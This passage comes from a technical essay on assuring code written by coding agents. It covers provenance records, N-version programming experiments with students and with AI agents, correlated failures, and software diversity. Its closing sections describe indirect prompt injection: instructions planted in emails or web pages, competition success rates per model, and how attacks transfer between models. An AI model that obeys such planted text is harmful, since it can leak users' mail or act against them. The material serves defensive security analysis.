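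The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The new calculations were slower. A test on a smaller model that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 after an improvement.

Deterministic inference of this kind would let a checker confirm where a connector came from. Given the model, the prompt and the settings, the checker could generate the code again and compare it with the saved copy, which would expose any later tampering. At a temperature above zero, the checker would also need the record of the random choices. Owners whose coding agents received identical input would get identical connectors, but this would rarely happen across 1,000 owners, because their requests differ, their copies of the assistant have changed in different ways, and a coding agent also reads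 error messages and search results as it works.

The guarantee is also fragile. Thinking Machines' researchers note that a different chip or software library version can still change the numbers. If the model runs only on its provider's servers, nobody else can repeat the generation, and the provider may not be able to either once it has retired the model. A deterministic model that writes a connector with a security flaw will also write the same flaw again.

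Diverse double-compiling can't be used to check one coding agent against another, because the method needs two compilers that give the same source the same meaning. An English request for an email connector leaves most of the decisions open, so two honest agents will write programs that behave differently. But the assessor of a connector has an advantage over Thompson's victims, who had clean source and a corrupted executable that nobody could read. A coding agent's output is source code, so the assessor can ignore the prompt and examine what the agent wrote.

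### A thousand saved sources

In the example of the 1,000 assistants, suppose each owner's system saves the connector's code, fixes the exact version of every outside package and signs the result. Anyone with access can then rebuild connector 412 without a model. Rebuilding would take little machine time. Builds in the nixpkgs study averaged a little over a minute each, and at that rate 1,000 connectors would take about 20 hours.

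At the end there would be 1,000 matches, each linking one program to one source. The sources would still differ from one another, so a red team's results for the first connector would apply to the others no better than before. Only experiments on failure correlation can show whether connectors written by the same model tend to share mistakes.

Finding rebuilders would be harder than it is for Debian. A few rebuilders can serve all of Debian's users because those users install the same packages. Only one person runs connector 412, and its code may include details of that person's work that they'd rather not share with strangers.

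If a researcher finds that one connector leaks mail, the developers can search the saved code of the other 999 for the same lines and warn the affected owners. This partly answers DiRienzo's complaint that a NanoClaw skill no longer has a version once Claude has written it into somebody's copy. A search for identical lines would miss connectors with the same flaw written in different code.

### Lockfiles for skills

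A lockfile is a standard way to keep outside software packages the same from one installation to the next. It lists the exact version of every component, usually with its hash. Several tools now do something similar for agents. MCPShield, for instance, records hashes of tool-server configurations so that users can detect changes.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes SkillFortify, a tool that produces lockfiles for agent skills. Skills can depend on other skills and may accept a range of versions. SkillFortify turns these requirements, together with limits on what each skill may access, into a logic problem, and a solver looks for a combination that satisfies all of them. The lockfile records that combination, a trust score for each skill and the result of an automatic analysis of its code. In a test with ten configurations, repeated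 runs gave identical lockfiles. The test was small, but the process involves no language model, so there is little reason to expect variation.

A good analysis result in the lockfile doesn't prove that a skill is harmless. Bhardwaj tested the analysis on 270 malicious skills and 270 harmless ones. It raised no false alarms, but its overall score implies that it missed 20 of the malicious skills. A lockfile that includes one of those 20 will install it every time. This risk is realistic, since Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on OpenClaw's marketplace in early 2026.

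Generated code leaves a further gap, because a lockfile can pin a skill without pinning the code that a coding agent writes after reading it. This hardly matters for NanoClaw's Telegram skill, since the agent copies existing files. But two owners with the same locked version of the *Customize* skill can end up with completely different email connectors. The lockfile would need another entry for each connector, with the hash of the code the agent wrote.

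### What a provenance record should name

That hash identifies the code but doesn't show where it came from. A provenance record, a signed statement of what software was made from, by whom and how, can supply that information. Kettle, a build system by André Arko and Amean Asad that featured in the May 2026 Reproducible Builds report, creates such records for ordinary software. The table lists what Kettle records and what a similar record for a model-written connector would have to add.

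| | Ordinary program, as in Kettle | Connector written by a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The exact version of the source | The owner's request, the skill's text and the state of the assistant's code beforehand |
| Tools | The compiler and related programs | The exact model and its settings, and the version and standing instructions of the coding agent |
| Outside material | The packages the program depends on | Those packages, and every web page, file and tool result that the agent read |
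| Surroundings | The build environment | The build environment, and the chips and software that ran the model |
| Result | Hashes of the finished files | Hashes of the generated code and the finished files, and a note of any edits by hand |

The material an agent reads is the easiest part to leave out, and it may be the most important for security. A web page with planted instructions could lead the agent to write a connector that leaks mail, even if the request, the skill and the model were sound. Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki raise a related problem with ordinary builds: a rebuilder can faithfully repeat a build that used the wrong tools or inputs. Their remedy, included in the June Reproducible Builds report, records which files the build process actually opens. A log of everything the coding agent opened would serve the same purpose and help anyone who later tried to replay its run.

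A provenance record is only as reliable as whoever signs it, so Tim Bastin and Jacek Galowicz, who rebuilt the release process of a security tool called DevGuard, argue that independently reproduced hashes protect against tampering better than provenance alone. Owners of a generated connector can have both reproduced hashes and a provenance record for the installation step, but they usually have only the record for the step when the model writes the code, because nobody can reliably repeat what the model did.

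The coding agent therefore shouldn't hold the signing key, since a misled or corrupted agent could sign a false account of its work. For a similar reason, Kettle runs the build in a protected virtual machine and has the processor's hardware sign the record, so the build machine's operator can't forge it. A model provider could similarly sign the text its model produced. This would establish which model wrote the code, but the owner's computer would still need a trustworthy record of what happened to the code between arrival and installation.

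## The Knight–Leveson experiment and its 2026 repeats

The 1,000 saved connectors have different texts but can still contain the same mistake, called a common fault. Software engineers have worried about common faults since the late 1970s because of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The computer runs all the versions on every input and accepts the majority's answer.

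The technique depends on versions failing independently, so that one version's failure on an input makes another's neither more nor less likely. Suppose each version fails on one input in 1,000. If failures are independent, two particular versions fail together on one input in a million, and a vote among three goes wrong on about three in a million. If all three contain the same mistake, the vote goes wrong as often as a single version would.

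By the mid-1980s engineers were relying on separately written programs to fail almost independently. Two such programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed. Swedish railways had a similar arrangement that turned the signals red if the outputs differed. Neither safeguard works when both programs are wrong in the same way, because their outputs then match.

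### Twenty-seven students and one missile-defence problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by Knight and Leveson in 1986, reported an experiment designed to test this assumption. They gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It checks 15 geometrical conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the answers using rules supplied with the input. It produces 241 yes-or-no results, and the researchers counted a failure if any of them was wrong.

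The students wrote in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with each other, though they could consult any reference book. Each had 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. The tests were different for each program because a single set would have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers ran the 27 accepted programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program that had already been through several million tests.

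Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

Even if programs failed independently, two or more would sometimes fail on the same input. If program *i* fails with probability *pᵢ*, the chance that none fails on a given input is the product of all the terms (1 − *pᵢ*). Subtracting from 1 both this and the chance that exactly one fails leaves the chance that two or more fail. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 as the expected number of such coincidences in a million inputs. The actual count was about ten times higher. Knight and Leveson expressed the gap as a z-statistic, the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected counts. It was 100.51, and they would have rejected independence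 at anything above 2.33.

They found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs used limited precision, so the answers differed in borderline cases. Another fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, because the surrounding code was different. The first program also failed in all 37 cases where the second did.

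Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, because other researchers had already used it and Knight and Leveson had rewritten it to remove ambiguities. One university's teaching couldn't explain the pattern either, since in their preliminary analysis every common fault appeared in programs from both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of these faults. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Another possibility was that testing removes individual slips but leaves shared misconceptions. If so, coding agents that test their own work until it runs may produce programs with fewer faults but a larger proportion of common ones.

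Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment did have limits, since the programs had at most about 1,000 lines and most of the students who wrote them had little experience outside their courses. Later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates, and Shape of Code takes this as a sign that using students raised the number of failures. Those studies also found common faults, in varying proportions.

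Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that when Knight and Leveson combined the programs in voting groups of three, the triples were on average ten times more reliable than single programs. But some triples were considerably worse than some single programs, so the average was little help to anyone who had to vouch for a particular system.

### Coding agents with the same specification

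In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students. They used 23 combinations of harness and model, across five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). Each combination wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. The agents received the original specification, 15 examples and the original function for comparing numbers, but no suggestions about how to solve the problem.

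Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve of the others never produced the required program, five crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer. The researchers ran the 48 accepted programs on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.20). Within single languages, the 13 Pascal programs failed together on 419 inputs, against an expected 2.70, and the totals for Python and Rust were also 419. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different harnesses in which both had failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

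Most of this came from one geometry error. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program needs the smallest circle that encloses them. Many agents instead computed the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, and the circumcircle has a radius of 13. The points therefore fit in a circle of radius 6, but a program that uses the circumcircle will report that they don't.

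Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation seems fair for a smaller group of failures, in which programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured an angle in a way the specification arguably allowed. It fits the circle mistake less well, because whether three points fit inside a circle is unambiguous. That mistake looks more like what Knight and Leveson described, where many authors take the same wrong shortcut on a hard part of the problem.

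The published counts allow a calculation of how many programs failed on these 419 inputs, a figure the paper doesn't give. The researchers formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and had each group vote. A group fails on an input when at least two of its members do. If 18 of the 48 programs fail on all 419 inputs, the number of groups that fail there is

C(18, 2) × 30 + C(18, 3) = 4,590 + 816 = 5,406,

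where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*. Ron and colleagues counted 5,452 groups with any failures. The remaining 46 are what one further pair of programs with a few failures in common would produce, since that pair can join any of the 46 others. The average number of failures per group also comes out right. So about three in eight of the programs, from several companies' models and in all three languages, seem to have contained the same mistake.

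| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 702 (calculated) | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Most programs to fail on one input | 8 | at least 18 (calculated) |

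The count of shared failures makes the agents look more independent than they were, because an input on which 18 programs fail adds one to the total, the same as an input on which two fail.

### How much voting helped

Voting on the outputs of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387.44 to 130.99, and 68% of the groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

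The averages overstate the benefit of voting, though. The one program with 10,469 failures accounts for 56% of all the failures in the single-program average, and voting easily masks most of one bad program's failures. Without that program, the other 47 average about 173 failures each, and by the same calculation as before, groups of three drawn from them average about 123, a reduction of less than a third. The median was zero both with and without voting.

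Voting gave very little protection against the common fault. A random program had a 37.5% chance of failing on the 419 inputs, and a random group of three had a 31% chance. The worst groups failed on all 419. The 11 accepted programs from Codex never failed, so anyone who had known to choose Codex would have done better than by voting. But the experiment covers only one problem, and that is no reason to expect Codex to be perfect on the next.

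Each owner of an email assistant runs only one connector, so there is no voting between versions. How often one generator repeats a mistake matters more for a fleet. Ron and colleagues couldn't measure this because each combination produced only one program per language.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 224 programming contest problems to solve in five languages. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt style. The styles were a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers excluded the programs that failed a basic check, which were about 41% of the total.

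The researchers then compared the remaining programs in pairs. If one program fails *F₁* of *T* tests and another fails *F₂*, they would be expected to fail together on *F₁F₂*/*T* tests by chance. For example, if one program fails four of 20 tests and the other fails five, the expected overlap is one test. The researchers measured how many standard deviations the actual overlap was above the expected overlap. The average was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Failures were therefore more correlated on edge cases, which a quick trial of a new program is least likely to include.

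They also measured what this correlation costs. Single programs solved a problem completely 88% of the time, and groups of three did so 90% of the time. Independent failures would have allowed a larger improvement, of which voting achieved a fraction of 0.43. The fraction depended mainly on where the programs came from:

| Programs in a group of three | Fraction of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.27 |
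| From different models | 0.44 |
| In the same language | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 |
| From the same style of prompt | 0.41 |
| From different styles of prompt | 0.44 |

With five programs from the same model, the fraction fell to 0.24. No combination of models beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which got 98% of its accepted programs entirely right.

Prompts made almost no difference, even when they asked for something unconventional. This suggests that 1,000 owners who word their requests differently may still get connectors with the same faults. But owners also ask for different features, and the experiment didn't test the effect of that.

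The researchers read roughly 650 of the faulty programs to see what had gone wrong. One task was to work out whether values on a grid were connected. Thirty-four programs failed it in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. They used totals such as the grid's dimensions without checking where the values were. Test results can therefore make faults look more varied than they are. Elsewhere, 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time came from four of the twelve models.

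Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because they are short and have one right answer. If failures are correlated even there, they reason, real software is unlikely to do better. This doesn't follow for connectors, because a vague request leaves many decisions to the coding agent. Two runs might make different decisions or the same habitual ones, and neither 2026 experiment can show which is more common.

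Neither study used the newest models. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest ones, partly because of cost. The newest Claude model in Ron and colleagues' experiment was Opus 4.6, but NanoClaw had moved to Opus 5.5 by September. Better models will probably write fewer faulty connectors, but the faults that remain may be just as correlated. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but that different programs from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests.

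In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Thomas (2026) suggested that different language models may share weaknesses, much as programmers with similar training do. He hoped for more research before anyone relied on the models' programs for safety.

### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a short proof that programs should be expected to fail on some of the same inputs, even when their programmers have nothing in common except the problem.

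Of all the programs that a process might produce from a specification, a proportion *q(x)* fail on input *x*. This is also the chance that a randomly drawn program fails on *x*. Averaging *q* over the inputs that arrive in use gives E[*q*], the average failure rate of these programs.

Now draw two programs separately. On a particular input *x*, each fails with probability *q(x)*, and one draw doesn't affect the other, so both fail with probability *q(x)*². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of this, E[*q*²]. The variance of *q*, which measures how much it changes from input to input, is by definition E[*q*²] − (E[*q*])². Rearranging gives

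E[*q*²] = (E[*q*])² + Var(*q*).

The first term on the right is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, so they fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard. Very reliable programs can still be far from independent if their few failures fall on the same inputs.

Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs. One arrives 99% of the time, and every program handles it correctly. The other four are rare, but between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each. A random program fails on 0.58% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034%. They actually fail together on 0.37%, over 100 times as often. If one program fails, the input must be one of the four rare ones, so the other program has a 64% chance of failing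 too.

The same calculation applies to the 48 programs written by coding agents. Eighteen of them fail on the same 419 inputs in a million, so two different programs drawn at random fail together on about 57 inputs in a million from this cause alone. If the programs failed independently, the expected rate would be the square of the average failure rate, or 0.15 in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee also considered larger votes, using an assumed population of programs with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, five versions would be enough to bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion. With realistic-looking variation in the failure rate between inputs, it took 17. And if more than half of all programs fail on some input, adding voters makes the vote more likely to fail on that input, because a larger group is more likely to have the same majority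 as the whole population.

Using different methods may help more than using different people. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the argument to two methods, A and B, which might be two programming languages or two coding agents. Each has its own pattern of difficulty, *q_A* and *q_B*, and the chance that a program from A and a program from B both fail is

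E[*q_A*] × E[*q_B*] + Cov(*q_A*, *q_B*).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose half of all emails contain attachments. Agent A's connectors fail only on 2% of the emails with attachments, and agent B's fail only on 2% of those without. Each kind fails on 1% of all emails, so if their failures were independent, a pair with one connector from each agent would fail together on one email in 10,000, but in this case the two never fail on the same email.

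Nobody can assume in advance that two methods complement each other this well. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data, and that the one negative result they found came from a rather contrived experiment. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, even the least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, failed together more often than chance predicts. Still, that pair achieved 0.59 of the possible gain in votes of three, well above the average, so measuring which models complement each other is worthwhile.

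### Sampling the 1,000 connectors

In 2001 Littlewood and colleagues thought *q(x)* would be almost impossible to estimate for a real project, because somebody would have to pay for many separately written programs. Coding agents have made it much easier. A developer can have a generator write 100 connectors from the same request, send each connector the same awkward emails, and count how many connectors mishandle each email. The owners' 1,000 connectors are also a sample of what the generator produces.

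Suppose each of the 1,000 connectors in a fleet has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that leaks mail. If the flaws are independent, the chance that no connector leaks is about 37%, as it was for exact copies facing one attack email, and the chance that more than five leak is below 0.1%. If the flaws are perfectly correlated, because the generator makes the mistake either every time or never, there is a 99.9% chance that no connector leaks and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average number of leaking connectors is one in both cases, and each owner runs the same risk. But an insurer, or anyone else who would have to deal with 1,000 leaks at once, has good reason to prefer independent flaws.

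The same correlation makes sampling more informative, because a mistake that could bring down much of the fleet is also easy to find in a few of its members. If a third of the connectors have a fault, the chance that a random ten include at least one of them is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%. Rare faults are much harder to catch:

| Connectors with the fault, out of 1,000 | Chance that a sample of 10 includes one | Chance that a sample of 60 includes one |
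|---|---|---|
| 333 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 40% | 96% |
| 10 | 10% | 46% |
| 1 | 1% | 6% |

An assessor who tests 60 random connectors and finds nothing wrong can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of the fleet's connectors are defective. If a share *s* were defective, the chance of 60 clean results would be about (1 − *s*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *s* is about 4.9%.

That still allows for nearly 50 leaking assistants. To bring the limit down to 1%, the assessor would have to test about 260 of the 1,000 connectors and find nothing. To have a 95% chance of including a single bad connector, they would have to test 950, which is almost as much work as testing them all. Sampling is therefore nearly useless for assuring any particular owner that theirs is safe.

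The calculation assumes a random sample. Owners who volunteer for testing are probably more careful than the rest, and their connectors may be better. A random sample needs a list of every installation and a way to reach the selected owners, which an open-source project may not have.

It also makes the much bigger assumption that the test detects the defect when it is there. The circumcircle mistake affected 419 inputs in a million, so 200 random tests had only about an 8% chance of exposing it in any one program. An assessor who sent the same 200 random emails to all 60 connectors could easily miss a fault this rarely triggered, even if 20 of them had it. It is better to send each connector a different 200, as Knight and Leveson did in their acceptance tests. The 20 faulty connectors would then face 4,000 different emails between them, and the chance of at least one failure would rise from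 8% to about 81%. This works only because the connectors share the fault. If each had its own rare fault, testing one would not reveal the faults in the others.

Random emails are a poor choice. Nogueira and colleagues' edge cases suggest concentrating on unusual messages, such as very large or oddly formatted ones, and an attacker will deliberately look for emails with a high *q(x)*. Comparing connectors also helps when nobody has worked out the right answer beforehand. If a third of connectors mishandle a message, ten chosen at random will almost certainly disagree about it. Some disagreements will be harmless, since owners asked for different things, but each gives the assessor a message to examine. The comparison will miss only a fault that nearly every connector contains, for instance because the skill's instructions never mention hidden text.

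Once a test email has exposed a flaw, the assessor can send the same email to the whole fleet. This can catch the same mistake in different code, though perhaps not in every connector that has it. The straight-line mistake of 1986 showed up on 231 inputs in one program and only 37 in another, so an assessor should try several variations of the email before clearing any connector.

The last assumption is that all the connectors came from the same generator. Suppose 900 owners had their connectors written before a change of model and 100 after it. A random sample of 60 will contain about six of the newer ones. Six clean results are compatible with a defect rate of up to 39% at the same level of confidence, so the sample is very weak evidence about the new model's work. The assessor should sample each group separately, which requires a provenance record naming the model that wrote each connector.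 Connectors written after any change to the model or to the skill's instructions need a new sample.

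## Attacks on varied software: memory randomisation and prompt injection

Differences between the 1,000 connectors make an assessor's work harder, but they could also hinder attackers. Someone who finds a way into one assistant can reuse it on the other 999 only if the assistants are alike. Some security researchers have therefore argued that software should vary on purpose.

Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) argued for varied software in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* by comparing computers to a biological population, where one disease can do far more damage if the population has lost its variety. Thousands or even millions of computers ran almost exactly the same system software, so an attack script written on one machine would probably work on the rest. If attackers had to rework every attack for each machine, only sites with valuable information would be worth attacking.

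People now call this the monoculture argument, after the practice of growing a single crop. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied it to Microsoft's near-monopoly of desktop computers. Geer lost a job as chief technology officer of a security company after co-writing the report. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer felt vindicated when Microsoft announced in March 2006 that it would add a kind of code scrambling to Windows Vista to make it more resistant to viruses and worms. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer credited Forrest with probably being the first to use the word "monoculture".

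### Varying the layout but not the function

These researchers mostly saw variety as a defence against attacks on a program's memory, such as the buffer overflow. A vulnerable program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an input and doesn't check that the input fits. If an attacker sends something longer, the excess overwrites the neighbouring memory, which often holds the address of the instruction the program will run next. By choosing what to write there, the attacker can take control of the program. But this requires knowing how the program's memory is arranged, and if every copy has the same arrangement, the attacker can work it out by studying their own copy.

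Forrest and colleagues changed a widely used compiler so that it added a random 8 to 64 bytes of unused space whenever a function reserved more than 16 bytes. This stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program. They acknowledged that the change disrupted only one step of the attack, and that another piece of information the attacker needed was still in a predictable place.

By 2014 there were dozens of such methods. *SoK*, a survey from that year by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, classifies them by what they change and when. An ordinary compiler chooses changes that make a program faster, such as swapping two instructions. A diversifying compiler makes some of these choices at random. It can replace instructions with equivalent ones, shuffle the order of functions or insert instructions that do nothing, so each user gets a different executable.

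Address-space layout randomisation (ASLR) happens later, each time the operating system loads a program and picks random starting addresses for the main areas of its memory. At the time of the survey, this was the only defence of its kind in general use. All the copies are the same file on disk and differ only when running, so an assessor can still compare them by their hashes.

Hashes don't help with a diversifying compiler, because every copy it produces is a different file. But an assessor can still rely on the compiler, which according to Larsen and colleagues "must preserve semantics above all", and so makes only changes that provably leave the program's meaning unchanged. Forrest and colleagues had a similar guideline, that a program should give identical output for identical input on every computer. A functional test of one copy is therefore good evidence about all of them. A flaw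 in the source code appears in every copy, and one correction to the source fixes them all. The copies differ only in how they behave once an attacker has pushed them outside the program's defined behaviour, and the defence depends on that difference.

### How many versions an attacker has to try

Random layouts are useful only if there are too many to guess. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, attacked a web server on a 32-bit Linux computer, where the address they needed had 16 random bits, giving 65,536 possible layouts. A wrong guess crashed a worker process, but the server replaced it with one that had the same layout, so the attackers could eliminate the possibilities one at a time. In ten trials, they took control in 29 to 810 seconds, with an average of 216.

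Choosing a new layout after every guess only doubles the average number of guesses an attacker needs, as one extra random bit would. With *n* random bits and a fixed layout, an attacker who never repeats a guess needs about 2ⁿ⁻¹ guesses on average, because the right answer is equally likely to be anywhere in the attacker's sequence of guesses. If the layout changes after every guess, each guess has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being right, so the average is 2ⁿ.

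More random bits make the attack much slower. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to have at least 40 random bits. At the speed of their attack, 24 additional bits would increase the average time from 216 seconds to about 115 years, and an attack that long would presumably be noticed.

An attacker would need about 60 hours to compromise 1,000 of the 32-bit servers one by one, each with its own memory layout. Shacham and colleagues concluded that randomisation on such machines only slightly slowed the spread of worms. Larsen and colleagues add that an attacker who can make a program reveal where something is in its memory may not need to guess.

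Variety can protect software without any secrets. *N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues including John Knight of the Knight–Leveson experiment, describes a system that runs several variants of a program on the same input and checks for differences in behaviour. The researchers build the variants so that no single input of the kind they are defending against can compromise all of them. This is much stronger than hoping that separately written programs will fail separately, but an assistant that runs only one connector can't use it.

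### Why generated connectors are a different kind of variety

A coding agent that writes a new connector has no original whose behaviour it must preserve. Two connectors can therefore differ in the behaviour that a safety test examines. Functional evidence about one diversified executable carries over to another, but an assessor can't assume the same for connectors.

The owners may not gain much protection in return, because the variety isn't random in the way a memory layout is. If an attacker sends one guess to each of 1,000 servers with 16 random bits, the chance of breaking into at least one is about 1.5%. In the 2026 repeat of the missile-defence experiment, about three in eight of the accepted programs seemed to contain the same mistake. If the same proportion of email connectors shared a flaw, a single message that exploited it would work on about 375 of 1,000 assistants.

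Secrecy is also weaker. Larsen and colleagues note that diversity works only if each copy's implementation stays private. An attacker may not be able to read connector 412, but can ask the same coding agent for 100 email connectors and look for weaknesses that recur. The last section recommended this method to assessors, and it is no harder for an attacker to use.

A developer could have a language model write varied versions of a program and then check that the variation is harmless. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) did this for 30 functions written in the language C, taken from open-source cryptography and multimedia projects. It asked a language model for different but equivalent versions of each function, in C or another language, Go. Since the model's answers weren't always right, every version had to compile by itself, compile as part of its project, pass the project's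 tests and satisfy a formal equivalence checker, a program that tries to prove that two pieces of code always give the same result. *Galápagos* discarded any version that the checker couldn't prove equivalent within its time and memory limits. This left 234 proven equivalents, 126 of which still differed from one another after compilation.

Their purpose was to guard against compiler bugs, but the method would also make the assessor's test evidence usable again, because a test of the original function would apply to every version proven equivalent to it. The method would be hard to apply to a whole connector, which communicates with servers, depends on outside packages and has no original to match. It might suit a small, important part, such as the function that removes hidden text from a message. The developers would have to get the original right first, since an equivalent version has the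 same flaws.

### Prompt injection

The attacks discussed so far target a program's code. Prompt injection can work even when the code does exactly what its author intended. The attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Two examples are the Copilot flaw mentioned at the start and the stranger's attempt, in property P, to get the owner's mail forwarded.

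No filter can recognise these instructions from the words alone. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send a report to a certain address. An agent asked to summarise the document should treat the instruction as part of the text, but an agent asked to carry out the document's instructions should send the report. Similarly, a request for confidential figures may be fine from a colleague but an attack from a stranger. Whether an attack succeeds therefore depends on the user's task and the system around the model, as well as on the model itself.

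In the fleet of 1,000 assistants, the attacker's text reaches the same model through connectors that differ from owner to owner. If all the connectors deliver the text, their differences offer no protection. How far one attack can spread then depends on how reliably it works on that model, and on whether owners using a different model would be any safer.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 participants made 271,588 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models, all from 2025. In the 41 scenarios, agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave its user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts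 against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to bring about. Real attackers usually lack this information. But a low rate per attempt gives little protection when attackers can easily try many times. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and the number of successes against every model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts.

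### Attacks that work on more than one model

Dziemian and colleagues then took 2,679 of the successful attacks and ran them on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten:

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | not comparable | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | 12–69% across all models |
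| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

The researchers think an attack that gets past strong safety training works widely because it exploits something basic about how models follow instructions. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

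Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and participants who had beaten one model could adapt the attack for another, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. Many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the same model, though at least half of those that had beaten Claude and GPT models still worked.

A second experiment, reported in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025), tested six models on the same 630 combinations of task and attack, using copies of popular websites. GPT-5, released in August 2025, fell for 80 of them, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, released that February, fell for 128. Of the 80 that worked on GPT-5, 90% (72) also worked on Claude. If the two models' failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been about 16 (80 × 128 / 630).

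The same 72 attacks account for only 56% of Claude's 128 failures. Korgul and colleagues report that attacks transfer well from strong models to weak ones and poorly in the other direction, but part of the difference arises because the same number of shared failures is a smaller share of a longer list. The overlap is real, but it doesn't have to come from a shared weakness in the models. Some tasks and web pages are probably easier to attack than others, and Eckhardt and Lee proved for programs that uneven difficulty is enough to make failures coincide.

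Under either explanation, giving half of a fleet's owners a second model wouldn't halve the damage from a good attack, particularly if the second model is the weaker one. Moving everybody to the more robust model would probably help more, even though it makes the fleet more uniform. In the competition's transfer test, the whole set of attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL.

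### Changing the software around the model

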